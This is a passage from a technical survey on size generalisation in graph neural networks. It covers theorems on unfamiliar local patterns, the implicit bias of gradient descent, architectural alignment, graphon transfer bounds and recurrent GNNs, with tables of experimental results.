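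The extra node creates only one new 1-pattern, degree 4. But all five nodes now have 2-patterns that did not occur in the four-node graph. Deeper networks therefore encounter unfamiliar patterns after smaller changes to the graph.

Two nodes with the same $d$-pattern always get the same output from a $d$-layer network, which is the 1-WL limit again. Let $C$ be a finite set of node features and $P$ a finite set of $d$-patterns from graphs with maximum degree $N$. Conversely, Yehudai and colleagues prove that for any choice of numbers $y_p$, one for each pattern $p$ in $P$, some ReLU network with $d+2$ layers outputs exactly $y_p$ at every node with pattern $p$. Its width is at most the larger of $(N+1)^d\,|C|$ and $2\sqrt{|P|}$.

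The construction first uses sum aggregation to count each node's neighbours of every kind. Each count $k$ is a whole number up to $N$. A weighted sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(k), \mathrm{ReLU}(k-1), \mathrm{ReLU}(k-2), \ldots$ can take any chosen value at each positive count, because each successive term affects only larger counts. The network can therefore mark every count separately, and after $d$ rounds each pattern has its own vector. The last layers map each vector to its chosen value, so the network is another lookup table, with one row per pattern. This mapping is possible because, by an earlier result, a small ReLU network can memorise any finite set of points.

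### Weights that fit small graphs and fail on large ones

A small change to the edge counter shows what this freedom allows. Suppose the network replaces each degree $k$ by

$$g(k)=k+100\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(k-3)$$

before summing and halving. If no training graph has a node of degree above 3, the extra unit always outputs zero, and the network counts every training graph correctly. On the five-node graph the unit adds 100 at node $c$, so the network reports 55 edges instead of 5. Putting a million in place of 100 makes the error far worse without changing the training error.

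The theorem for whole-graph tasks extends this trick. It assumes that the training and test distributions each contain finitely many graphs, that some network of depth $d$ solves the task, and that every test graph contains a node whose $d$-pattern never occurs in training. Then some network of depth at most $d+3$ solves the task perfectly on the training distribution but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. The proof adds a coordinate that equals 0 at patterns that occur in training and 1 at patterns that don't. The readout sums this coordinate over the nodes, and the last layer multiplies the sum by a large number.

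For tasks with a separate answer at each node, the damage depends on how common the unfamiliar patterns are. Let $P_1^d(A)$ be the probability that a node in the training distribution has a pattern in the set $A$, and $P_2^d(A)$ the same for the test distribution. For any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a network of depth at most $d+2$ that gives the wrong answer at fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training nodes and at a fraction

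$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_{A:\,P_1^d(A)<\varepsilon}P_2^d(A)$$

of test nodes. If some patterns cover under 1 per cent of the training nodes and 60 per cent of the test nodes, a network can be wrong on just those nodes. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has an edge with probability $p$, doubling the number of nodes doubles the expected degree. For large $n$, graphs with $n$ and $2n$ nodes almost never share any pattern with $d \ge 1$, so the bad network can be wrong nearly everywhere on the larger graphs.

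These theorems need a network with enough width and more layers than the task requires. The bound on the width grows quickly. With degrees up to 25, three layers and no features, it is $26^3=17{,}576$. The bound is this large because the theorems control every pattern separately. However, a single unit that switches on above the largest training degree is enough to make an edge counter fail on graphs with higher degrees.

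On a node task, a $d$-layer network that is right on every $d$-pattern in the training set is also right on any larger graph made of the same patterns. This does not always hold for whole-graph tasks, which add a readout and usually a feedforward network after it. The readout's sum over the nodes grows with the graph even if every pattern appeared in training, so the feedforward network can receive inputs outside its training range.

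### Counting edges at a single density

The theorems establish that bad weights exist. In one very simple case, Yehudai and colleagues also work out where gradient descent ends up. Their model is the linear edge counter from the earlier example with rings, plus a weight $w_1$ on each node's own value. With $w_2$ as the weight on the neighbours' sum and $b$ as the constant, the squared error on a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges is

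$$L=\big(n(w_1+b)+2m\,w_2-m\big)^2.$$

Suppose every training graph has exactly twice as many edges as nodes. Substituting $m=2n$ gives

$$L=n^2\,(w_1+b+4w_2-2)^2,$$

which is zero on the whole plane $w_1+b+4w_2=2$. For every such graph, whatever its size, the gradient lies along the direction $(1,1,4)$ in the order $w_1$, $b$, $w_2$. If all three weights start at zero, they keep the form $(t,t,4t)$ throughout training. The plane then requires $t+t+16t=2$, so gradient descent with a small enough step settles at

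$$w_1=b=\tfrac19,\qquad w_2=\tfrac49 .$$

The trained network predicts $(2n+8m)/9$ edges. This is exactly right for a graph with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, and for one with a million nodes and two million edges. For $n=100$ and $m=1{,}000$, it predicts about 911 edges. The error is $(m-2n)/9$, which is zero for a graph of any size at the training ratio of two edges per node. At any other ratio the prediction is wrong, even if the graph is no larger than the training graphs.

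As with the rings, only a graph with a different ratio settles the weights. If $m=3n$, a perfect fit also requires $w_1+b+6w_2=3$, and subtracting the first equation leaves $2w_2=1$. In general a graph with $m=rn$ requires

$$w_1+b+2r\,w_2=r,$$

and any two different values of $r$ force $w_2=\tfrac12$ and $w_1+b=0$, which is correct for every graph. Gradient descent reaches these values from any starting point.

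If the training graphs all have the same ratio of edges to nodes, random starting weights don't lead the network to the right solution. Gradient descent moves to the point on the plane nearest its start, and the probability that this point has $w_2=\tfrac12$ is zero. Standard regularisation helps only by luck. The squares of the weights sum to 0.22 for the wrong solution above and to 0.25 for the right one with $w_1=b=0$, so a penalty on squares favours the wrong one. The absolute values sum to 0.67 and 0.5, so a penalty on those would favour the right one here, but it would fail if the training graphs had fewer than half as many edges as nodes. Which solution an optimiser reaches is a separate question, with a theory that goes well beyond this example.

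### Does training find the bad weights?

One objection is that the existence of bad solutions proves little, because any flexible model has weights that fit its training data and fail elsewhere, yet trained networks often generalise well. The edge-counting result addresses this objection for one linear layer, and there are related proofs for classification.

*Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which the correct label depends only on the sum of the node features, so the network should ignore the edges. The paper proves that, for a one-layer linear network trained on graphs in which every node has degree $r$, gradient descent converges to $w_2=r\,w_1$, where both weights are now vectors. The network therefore relies heavily on the edges, although $w_2=0$ would fit the training graphs just as well. The ratio between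 the two weights of the edge counter trained at $m=2n$ likewise equals the average degree, which is 4.

On graphs where every node has the same degree, the reliance on edges does no harm, because it multiplies the whole sum by a positive number, which does not change its sign. On graphs with uneven degrees, it distorts the sum by giving more weight to nodes with more neighbours. After training on graphs of degree 5, a node with $k$ neighbours has weight $1+5k$. In a star with 19 leaves, the centre has weight 96 and each leaf has weight 6, so the centre's features can decide the label. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that a network trained on graphs of degree 5 kept 100 per cent accuracy on graphs of degree 10 and 15, but reached only 75.9 per cent on stars. They also prove that some pairs of training and test distributions lead to an error of at least one quarter, even with unlimited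 training data.

These proofs cover linear networks with one layer. For deeper, nonlinear networks, Yehudai and colleagues ran experiments. They froze a teacher network with random weights and used its outputs as labels to train a student network. The student had the same architecture but twice the width (64 instead of 32), so some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly on graphs of every size. If the student fails on larger graphs, a lack of expressive power is therefore not the cause.

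The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.3. The networks had one, two or three layers with sum aggregation, a sum readout and a small feedforward network at the end. Training used Adam with a penalty on squared weights and stopped according to the error on held-out small graphs. That error was effectively zero in every experiment. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

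With the edge probability fixed at 0.3, the error rose steadily as the test graphs grew from 50 to 150 nodes, and kept rising in a further test up to 500 nodes. The students generalised much better when the edge probability fell as the graphs grew, keeping the average degree constant. In another test, where all graphs had 100 nodes and only the edge probability varied, from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was smallest at 0.15, which gives roughly the average degree of the training graphs. Widening the range of training sizes towards 150 nodes also reduced the error on graphs of 150 nodes. Deeper networks did worse, as the growth in the number of patterns would suggest.

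The contrast is very large for three-layer networks tested on 100-node graphs. The figures below are average losses scaled by the size of the targets or predictions, so they can be compared across a row but not down a column. The basic network and GIN both use sum aggregation.

| Target | Basic, degree doubled | Basic, degree kept | GIN, degree doubled | GIN, degree kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output for the graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |
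| Number of edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |
| Teacher's output at each node | 3,500 | 0.02 | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Degree of each node | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |

The task in the last row is to find a node's degree, which takes only one sum over its neighbours. The networks learned to do this on small graphs but failed when the degrees doubled.

Larger sums magnify small errors in the weights, but this explains only part of the increase in loss. Doubling the degree roughly doubles the values at each of three layers, which multiplies an existing error by about 8 and its square by about 64. The loss on the teacher's graph output rose by a factor of 450,000, so the students must also have computed a different function at the higher degrees.

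The losses vary widely around these averages, though. For the teacher's output at each node, the basic network's average loss of 3,500 has a standard deviation of 9,240. If this average also covers ten seeds, one or two bad runs must account for most of it, because ten non-negative numbers can hardly vary more than that relative to their mean. Such variation would be expected if the random starting weights determine whatever the data doesn't. It also makes the average a poor guide to a typical run on this task. The losses for edge counts varied less, with a standard deviation only a third larger than the mean.

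The best evidence that missing information causes the failure is that adding a little of it greatly reduces the error. Yehudai and colleagues added labelled graphs of 100 nodes to the training set and gave them the same total weight as the small graphs. One such graph reduced the basic network's edge-counting loss from 1.9 million to 679, five reduced it to 95 and ten to 43. For node degrees, one graph reduced the loss from 363 to 0.27. The architecture and optimiser stayed the same. The linear edge counter improved in a similar way when it received a second ratio, except that the deeper networks still had some error.

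Training on large graphs and testing on small ones failed in the same way. Students tested on graphs of 50 nodes had a far larger error after training on 190 to 200 nodes than after training on 90 to 100. The difficulty therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test graphs, and testing on larger graphs is only one way to produce that mismatch.

### Small and large graphs in real data

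Yehudai and colleagues (2021) also tested three-layer networks on seven yes-or-no classification tasks from biology and social networks. They trained the networks on the smaller half of the graphs in each dataset and tested them on the largest tenth. Average accuracy was 70.0 per cent on held-out small graphs and 63.5 per cent on large ones.

They then trained the networks on the patterns in large graphs without using labels from those graphs. For each node, a program follows the edges outwards for a fixed number of steps and records how many nodes of each type it reaches at each step, counting a node every time it is reached. The network first learns to predict these counts on both small and large graphs. Its message-passing weights then stay fixed while a new output network learns the real task from the labelled small graphs. This pretraining raised the average accuracy on large graphs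 to 67.5 per cent. Learning both tasks at the same time gave 63.6 per cent.

The individual datasets fit the theory less closely. In the table, the pattern distance compares how often the most common 2-patterns occur in small and large graphs, and ranges from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no overlap). The last column gives the share of graphs in the first of the two classes.

| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large, with pretraining | First class, small to large |
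|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 44.0% | 45% to 65% |
| Twitch | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 39% to 58% |
| IMDB-Binary | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 49% to 56% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 84.7% | 42% to 90% |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 62% to 19% |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 62% to 21% |
| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | 74.9% | 35% to 80% |

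Accuracy fell by almost ten points on NCI1, where the patterns hardly differ, but did not fall on Proteins, where they differ much more. The class balance also changes with graph size in every dataset, sometimes drastically. A network that has learned which class is more common among small graphs can therefore lose accuracy on large ones even without unfamiliar patterns. Always predicting the more common class among the large graphs would give an average accuracy of about 73 per cent, higher than any of the trained networks. The fall from 70.0 to 63.5 per cent shows that size is a problem in real datasets, but it can't be attributed to $d$-patterns alone.

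The gain from pretraining is better evidence, because the extra task contains information about patterns but not about labels. Pretraining did not help on every dataset, though, and accuracy fell slightly on D&D. On eight tasks from a large molecular dataset, the average was 70.9 per cent with pretraining and 71.9 per cent without, after features that the method could not handle were removed.

### Which differences matter

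An unfamiliar pattern makes failure possible but not certain. *The Structure Gap* (2026) describes networks that learn whether a path joins two given nodes, from graphs of 8 nodes with edge probabilities between 0.05 and 0.35. Using the same range on 24 nodes raises the average degree from about 1.4 to 4.6, yet the accuracy of a four-layer network fell only from 99.97 to 95.48 per cent. Part of that loss may have another cause, because four layers carry information across only four edges and larger sparse graphs can have longer paths.

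*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) accepts that a shift in local structure, rather than a lack of capacity, caused the failures of 2021, but leaves open which properties of that structure control transfer between sizes. Degree is the obvious candidate. Van Langendonck and colleagues found GIN highly sensitive to a change of four in the average degree when the training graphs had few edges. Keeping the average degree constant does not ensure transfer, however. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks to count edges on graphs that grow one node at a time, where each new node attaches to four existing ones and is more likely to attach to those with many neighbours. As these graphs grow, the average degree stays near 8 while the largest degree rises. Networks with two or three layers still got worse between 50 and 500 nodes.

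The role of such highly connected nodes, or hubs, is clearer in a study of systems that change over time. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, gave each node $i$ a number $x_i$ that changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=f(x_i)+\sum_{j\in N(i)}h(x_i)\,k(x_j).$$

They replaced $f$, $h$ and $k$ with small neural networks and trained them on simulated histories from a single graph of 64 nodes. The data came from five known systems of exactly this form, including disease spread, chemical reactions and population growth, so the architecture suited the task as well as possible. They then tested the networks on graphs with up to 8,192 nodes.

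When the nodes had fairly similar degrees, the error stayed constant or rose slowly for all five systems. When the graphs contained strong hubs, it rose markedly for every system except the disease model. With moderate variation in degree, only the disease and chemical models transferred well. How tightly the neighbours of a node were connected to each other made little difference.

Laber and colleagues attribute the difference to how a node's value depends on its degree. In their population model the equation is $dx_i/dt=-\tfrac12x_i^2+\sum_j\sqrt{x_j}$. A node with $k$ neighbours of value 1 settles at $\sqrt{2k}$, which is about 4.5 for 10 neighbours and 45 for 1,000. The learned functions then receive inputs far outside the range in the 64-node graph. In the disease model $x_i$ is the probability of infection, which can't exceed 1 however many neighbours a node has. The hubs in the large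 graphs have unfamiliar degrees in both models, but the inputs to the learned functions leave the training range only in the population model. Requiring inputs to leave that range is a narrower condition than the one in the theorems, and it explains why some unfamiliar patterns are harmless.

### Matching degree or matching density

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, found a case in which transfer still works when the degree changes. Several agents each control some of the edges in a network of pipes, and a coalition is worth the largest flow that its edges can carry from a source to a sink. The Banzhaf value measures an agent's influence as the average amount by which it raises the flow when it joins a coalition, taken over all coalitions of the other agents. The neural networks predict each agent's share of the total influence. They were trained on random graphs of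 20, 50 or 100 nodes, with 160,000 graphs for each combination of size, number of agents and edge probability.

Networks transferred better from small graphs to large ones than from large to small, although accuracy fell as the difference in size grew. For GINE, a version of GIN that also uses edge features, transfer between sizes was best on complete graphs, where every possible edge is present, even though node degrees grow about fivefold between 20 and 100 nodes. Networks trained on these complete graphs failed on graphs with fewer edges. In a complete graph every intermediate node connects directly to the source and the sink, so the flow consists of two-step paths and the network never has to handle longer ones in training. GINE networks trained at edge probabilities of 0.6 or 0.7 transferred much better between densities.

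In the student-teacher tests, the degree had to stay the same, and keeping the density constant led to failure. The two results need not conflict, because what has to match depends on how the network combines its inputs.

| Random graph | Average sum over neighbours | The same divided by the number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes, edge probability 0.3 | about 15 | about 0.3 |
| 500 nodes, edge probability 0.3 | about 150 | about 0.3 |
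| 500 nodes, edge probability 0.03 | about 15 | about 0.03 |

The first graph resembles the third for a network that sums, and the second for a network that divides by the number of nodes. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea. It treats small inputs and equivalent large ones as the same point in a limit space, and shows that a model transfers between sizes exactly when it is continuous on that space. Which inputs count as equivalent depends on the data and the task. The target also matters, because a network that divides by the number of nodes can give the same output on the first two graphs, which is right for the density of edges but wrong for their number.

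Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, work out the dense case. Graph foundation models are networks that developers train on many kinds of graphs and then reuse. The theory assumes that each graph comes from a graphon, a function $W(x,y)$ that gives the strength or probability of an edge between two nodes at random positions $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. For message-passing networks that divide by the number of nodes, the difference between the outputs on two graphs is at most

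$$L\,(1+C)\,(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{gra}}+\varepsilon_2).$$

Here $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $C$ measures how much its positional encodings change when the graph changes slightly. The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far each graph is from its own graphon, and they shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The middle term is the distance between the two graphons, which does not shrink as the graphs grow. The network therefore gives similar outputs for two large graphs from the same graphon, even if their sizes differ. The bound applies only to dense graphs, and it does not show that the outputs are accurate.

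### The mix of sizes in training

Zhu and colleagues tested whether it is best to train on the largest graphs available, as it might be if large graphs represent their graphon better. They trained networks to identify which of eight graphons had produced a graph. The training set always contained 100,000 nodes in total, divided among graphs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 nodes, and the test set added graphs of 2,048 nodes. A total of 100,000 nodes is enough for about 780 of the smallest training graphs or 97 of the largest.

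As the budget shifted towards larger graphs, the error on 2,048 nodes quickly fell almost to zero. The error on sizes within the training range rose, because the networks had too few small graphs to learn from. The total error therefore fell at first and then rose. The same happened with GIN and with a simpler network that used only positional encodings and ignored the edges. The training graphs have to cover the full range of sizes on which the network will run, including the small ones.

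The same paper tests a way to extend the coverage. For each class, a program estimates a graphon from the training graphs and uses it to generate artificial graphs that are on average twice as large. Adding 1 per cent of these reduced the error when the original mix put nearly all the budget at one end of the range, but made little difference when the mix was already balanced.

Results on three real datasets were mixed, and those tests split the graphs into training and test sets in the usual way, not by size. On COLLAB, the error fell from 0.438 to 0.407 with 1 per cent artificial graphs but rose to 0.475 with 5 per cent. On REDDIT-BINARY, 1 per cent raised the error from 0.411 to 0.437. On IMDB-BINARY, the error was 0.4631 in four of the six settings, including the one without artificial graphs, which could happen if the network assigned nearly every graph to the same one of the two classes.

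## How architecture steers what gradient descent learns

Several functions usually fit the small training graphs, and gradient descent has a built-in bias towards some of them. In the edge-counting example, it learned a wrong one. Whether this bias helps or hurts on larger graphs depends partly on the architecture, which determines what the trainable parts still have to learn.

### Straight lines beyond the training data

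*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies how ReLU networks trained by gradient descent behave outside the range of their training data.

A single unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, so that $x=tv$, the value inside the ReLU is $t\,(w\cdot v)+b$, which changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. In a network with one layer of such units, each unit adds at most one bend, and beyond the last bend the output is a straight line.

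Every finite ReLU network eventually becomes straight in this way, but the last bend could lie far from the data. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent bends little there. Its slope along any direction approaches a constant, and is within $\varepsilon$ of that constant once the distance $t$ along that direction is of the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, random starting weights with a particular scaling, and infinitely small training steps. In this limit, known as the neural tangent kernel regime, each weight hardly moves from its starting value. The bends therefore stay close to their random starting positions, and few of them lie far out. Real, finite-width networks behaved the same way in experiments that varied depth, width, learning rate and batch size. Straight lines explained more than 99 per cent of the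 variation in their predictions outside the training range.

The earlier straight-line estimate of $n^2$ at $n=200$ used the curve's exact slope at $n=50$. The table shows what a network predicts if it instead fits the curve from 0 to 50 with straight pieces whose endpoints lie on the curve at regular intervals, then extends the last piece to $n=200$. The correct value is 40,000.

| Distance between bends | Largest error up to $n=50$ | Slope after $n=50$ | Prediction for $n=200$ |
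|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 156 | 75 | 13,750 |
| 10 | 25 | 90 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 95 | 16,750 |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 17,350 |

Even a perfect fit at every whole number up to 50 leaves an error of 57 per cent, which would explain why GPS failed on $|V|^2$ beyond its training sizes. The virtual-node network computes the square with its sums, so its feedforward parts only have to pass numbers on unchanged, and extrapolating in a straight line is correct for that task.

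The network must still learn the right linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer network learns a linear target everywhere, given enough training data with inputs in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error outside the training range was much larger when one input never varied in training or when some inputs always had the same sign. The edge counter trained at a single density is an extreme case because its inputs, the numbers of nodes and edges, all lay in one direction.

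Counts, degrees and distances are never negative, so the feedforward parts of a graph network often receive inputs from only part of the space. The theorem about linear targets doesn't cover those cases.

### Moving the non-linear step into the aggregation

One step of the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths replaces the distance $d_u$ of each node $u$ by

$$\min_{v\in N(u)}\big(d_v+w_{vu}\big),$$

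where $w_{vu}$ is the weight of the edge from $v$ to $u$. A message-passing layer with minimum aggregation computes

$$h_u \leftarrow \min_{v\in N(u)} \mathrm{MLP}(h_u,h_v,w_{vu}).$$

The feedforward network inside this layer only has to add two numbers. With sum aggregation, it would also have to help find the minimum, which is a nonlinear task, so its linear extrapolation would be wrong for larger distances.

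Xu and colleagues generalise this into a hypothesis about networks that could compute the target with linear functions in place of their feedforward parts, a property they call linear algorithmic alignment. They hypothesise that for such a network, some training set should lead gradient descent to a solution that also works outside the training range. The designer has to build the non-linear steps into the architecture or the input features, which requires knowing something about the solution in advance.

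They prove the hypothesis for one task, finding the largest degree in a graph whose nodes all have the same feature. The network has one message-passing layer with sum aggregation, which gives each node a vector proportional to its degree, and a maximum readout. The theorem's condition on the training set uses four numbers for each graph, and the lists of four must span a four-dimensional space. A very small training set can satisfy it:

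| Training graph | Largest degree | Smallest degree | Largest degree × nodes that have it | Smallest degree × nodes that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 3 leaves | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Star with 5 leaves | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Path of 5 nodes | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

No row is a weighted sum of the other three. By the theorem, an infinitely wide network trained on these four graphs learns to compute the largest degree of any graph. Rings alone can never satisfy the condition, however many the training set contains, because the first two numbers in a ring's row are always 2 and the last two are always equal.

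A sum readout fails on this task. In a graph with $n$ nodes that all have degree $k$, every node ends up with the same vector, and the readout multiplies it by $n$. As $n$ grows, the input to the final feedforward network moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, so the output eventually becomes a straight line in $n$. The output can stay near $k$ only if the line's slope is zero, and then it equals one of finitely many constants determined by the final network, none of which is near $k$ when $k$ is large enough.

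This argument applies to every finite network with a sum readout, whatever its weights. No such network can express the largest degree at every input size, so we can't tell from the sum network's failure in training whether gradient descent's preference did any harm.

In the experiments, networks with a maximum readout were better at finding a graph's largest degree, and networks with minimum aggregation and a minimum readout were better at finding shortest paths. The advantage was much smaller inside the training range, where a feedforward network can approximate the missing maximum or minimum step. For the largest degree, training on trees, complete graphs or general random graphs worked well, while training on rings, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4 led to larger errors, as the theorem predicts. For shortest paths, errors were largest when the training graphs were very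 sparse or very dense.

A third task was to predict the motion of bodies that attract each other by gravity. The networks failed on unseen masses and distances when their inputs were raw positions and masses. They did better when each edge carried the other body's mass times the displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. These edge features add no new information, but they leave the network only linear steps to learn.

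### Why larger graphs can need more steps

Minimum aggregation alone is not enough to compute shortest paths in large graphs, because information travels only one edge per layer. In a network with $K$ layers, a node receives no information from a source more than $K$ edges away. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*, by Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev, gives reachability (whether a path leads from one node to another) as a simple property that a fixed number of layers cannot decide.

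Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, calculate the smallest possible error for such tasks. In one example, the nodes of a ring carry independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target at each node is the sum of all numbers within $r$ steps, divided by $\sqrt{2r+1}$ so that its variance is also 1. A network with $K<r$ layers sees $2K+1$ of the $2r+1$ numbers, so its mean squared error is at least

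$$1-\frac{2K+1}{2r+1}.$$

For $K=5$ and $r=50$ this limit is 0.89, compared with an error of 1 for a network that always answers 0. If $r$ grows with the ring, further training cannot bring a five-layer network's error below the limit.

But a long computation doesn't always need distant information. In another example, each node repeatedly updates its value to $\alpha$ times its neighbours' average plus $1-\alpha$ times its own fixed input. Stopping after $k$ steps gives a mean squared error of at most $\alpha^{2k}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, five steps reduce the error to at most 0.001 on a ring of any size, even if the full computation takes thousands of steps.

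### What repetition makes expressible

Recurrence, the remedy proposed in Rosenbluth's thesis, repeats the same layer (or the same short sequence of layers) as often as the input requires. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025) prove in *Repetition Makes Perfect* that a recurrent network with a single layer, sum aggregation and finite-precision weights can compute any computable function exactly on graphs of every size, provided the function gives two nodes the same output whenever their graphs have equal size and 1-WL never separates the nodes.

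Each node must also receive the size of the graph as input. Without it, a node in a ring of three and a node in a ring of six would receive identical messages at every step, so the network could not give them different outputs. One coordinate of each node's vector acts as a "finished" flag, and the node's output is the value of another coordinate when the flag turns to 1.

Earlier recurrent designs either needed the graph size in this way or were not guaranteed to stop. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that stops without being given the graph size. It can express every yes-or-no node property definable in the graded modal μ-calculus, a logic of repeated local rules that can express reachability.

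These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but those weights look hard to learn. Rosenbluth and Grohe store strings of bits in the digits of single numbers. In their binary encoding, the thirtieth bit changes the number by about one part in a billion, so a small error in a weight could destroy that bit.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to a theory of training. It proves that a network can learn to execute local algorithms exactly on graphs of bounded degree. The network executes instructions that act on single bits, so one step of the algorithm may take several repetitions. Learned message flooding, in which nodes pass a message to their neighbours, works on graphs of any size. But breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford need a numbered label for every node, and labels of $\ell$ bits can distinguish only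 $2^\ell$ nodes.

### What trained recurrent networks do

*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) and *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reported early tests on larger graphs, and Wang and colleagues ran a newer one in 2026. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a related network that repeats an attention layer. The tests differ in what determines when the computation stops and in whether training includes labels for the intermediate steps.

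| Work | Training graphs | Test graphs | Repetitions | Stopping | Labels for intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veličković and colleagues | 20 nodes | up to 1,500 nodes | at most one per node | learned from labels | yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 4 to 33 nodes | up to 5,000 nodes | increase with the distance | learned without labels | no |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 to 200 nodes | 1,000 to 20,000 nodes | target takes 5 steps at 200 nodes and up to 50 at 20,000 | chosen on validation graphs | with and without |
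| Yang and colleagues | 4-node paths, 32 nodes in total | 16-node paths, 32 nodes in total | 3 in training, 6 in testing | chosen by the experimenter | no |

Veličković and colleagues trained their networks to imitate breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford at the same time, and mainly measured how often the networks identified the previous node on the shortest path. With maximum aggregation, the final accuracy was 96.8 per cent at 20 nodes, 88.8 per cent at 100 and 67.7 per cent at 1,500. Between 20 and 100 nodes, it fell from 93.2 to 43.9 per cent with mean aggregation and from 80.5 to 37.3 per cent with sum aggregation. Maximum aggregation can compute the minimum that Bellman-Ford needs by reversing the signs, so the ranking agrees with linear algorithmic alignment.

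They also trained the maximum network without labels for the intermediate distances. At 20 nodes it did almost as well as it had with them, with 95.6 per cent, but at 100 nodes it reached only 78.8 per cent, ten points lower than with the labels.

Tang and colleagues used no such labels. After each repetition $k$, their network computes a confidence $c_k$ between 0 and 1 that it should stop. The probability of stopping at exactly that point is

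$$p_k=c_k\prod_{i<k}(1-c_i),$$

and the output is the average of the node vectors after each repetition, weighted by $p_k$. The network runs until the probability of continuing is negligible. Because the output changes smoothly with the confidences, gradient descent can train the layer and the stopping rule together.

The main test was shortest paths on lobster graphs, trees in which every node is within two edges of one central path. Their network found the shortest path in every test, on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. A stack of 30 separate layers of the same design, without repetition, succeeded in 1.6 per cent of cases at 5,000 nodes. The number of repetitions stayed close to half the distance between the two end nodes, the minimum needed for information from both ends to meet. A version with a fixed number of repetitions, set to the largest graph size, succeeded in 91.7 per cent of cases.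 The authors attribute its failures to errors that built up during unnecessary steps.

Wang and colleagues found a case in which extra repetitions did not help without intermediate labels. They computed the targets by applying a known averaging rule a set number of times, and in three of the four families of targets that number grew with graph size. In one version, training compared the network's state after $k$ repetitions with the true result after $k$ steps. The best number of repetitions on large graphs then closely tracked the number of steps in the target, except in the fastest-growing family. In that family, the best number levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth, although the target took up to 50 steps.

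In the other version, training compared the state after every repetition with the final answer. The best number of repetitions stayed at the training depth for all four families, and error rose with more repetitions. This training rewards a layer that jumps to the answer immediately, which the true one-step rule doesn't do. Tang and colleagues trained only the weighted output, so their layer could approach the answer gradually. This may be why their network worked without intermediate labels, though the tasks and layers also differ.

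The rule in these experiments also makes errors easier to control, because each step shrinks the difference between two states by a factor $\rho<1$. If the learned layer makes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the total error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, or $10\varepsilon$ for $\rho=0.9$, however many steps follow. The addition in Bellman-Ford does not shrink these differences. A practical weakness of the method is that the authors chose the number of repetitions separately for each test size, using validation graphs. They leave choosing it without labels to future work.

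The same paper reports a test in which networks predict the positions of circuit cells in chip designs. After pretraining on designs of at most 500 cells and further training on designs of 500 to 1,000, the recurrent network had an error of 5.30 on designs of 2,400 to 2,800 cells, compared with 7.54 for a network of fixed depth. The recurrent network used only two repetitions, so the result provides little evidence about long computations.

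In a smaller example, Wittig and colleagues trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman-Ford, then applied it repeatedly to predict more steps on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes. It did better than a two-layer network applied once to the three-step task, and about as well as a three-layer network trained on three steps.

### A preference that shows only after more repetitions

Yang and colleagues work out exactly how training at a fixed number of repetitions can go wrong. Their network decides which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. It uses attention without the softmax and rescales each row of its output to sum to 1. Let $P$ be a matrix that moves information one step along the edges of a graph with $N$ nodes, and let $E$ be the matrix whose entries all equal $1/N$. For suitable starting weights, the state after $t$ repetitions is

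$$H_t=E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\big(P^{3^t}-E\big),$$

where training determines the single number $\gamma$. Each repetition triples the number of steps along the edges. With $\gamma=1$ the network computes $P^{3^t}$ exactly, and extra repetitions do no harm. With $\gamma<1$ the output drifts towards $E$, in which every pair of nodes looks equally connected.

If the training graphs have more than one connected component on average, gradient descent with $K$ repetitions and very small steps converges to

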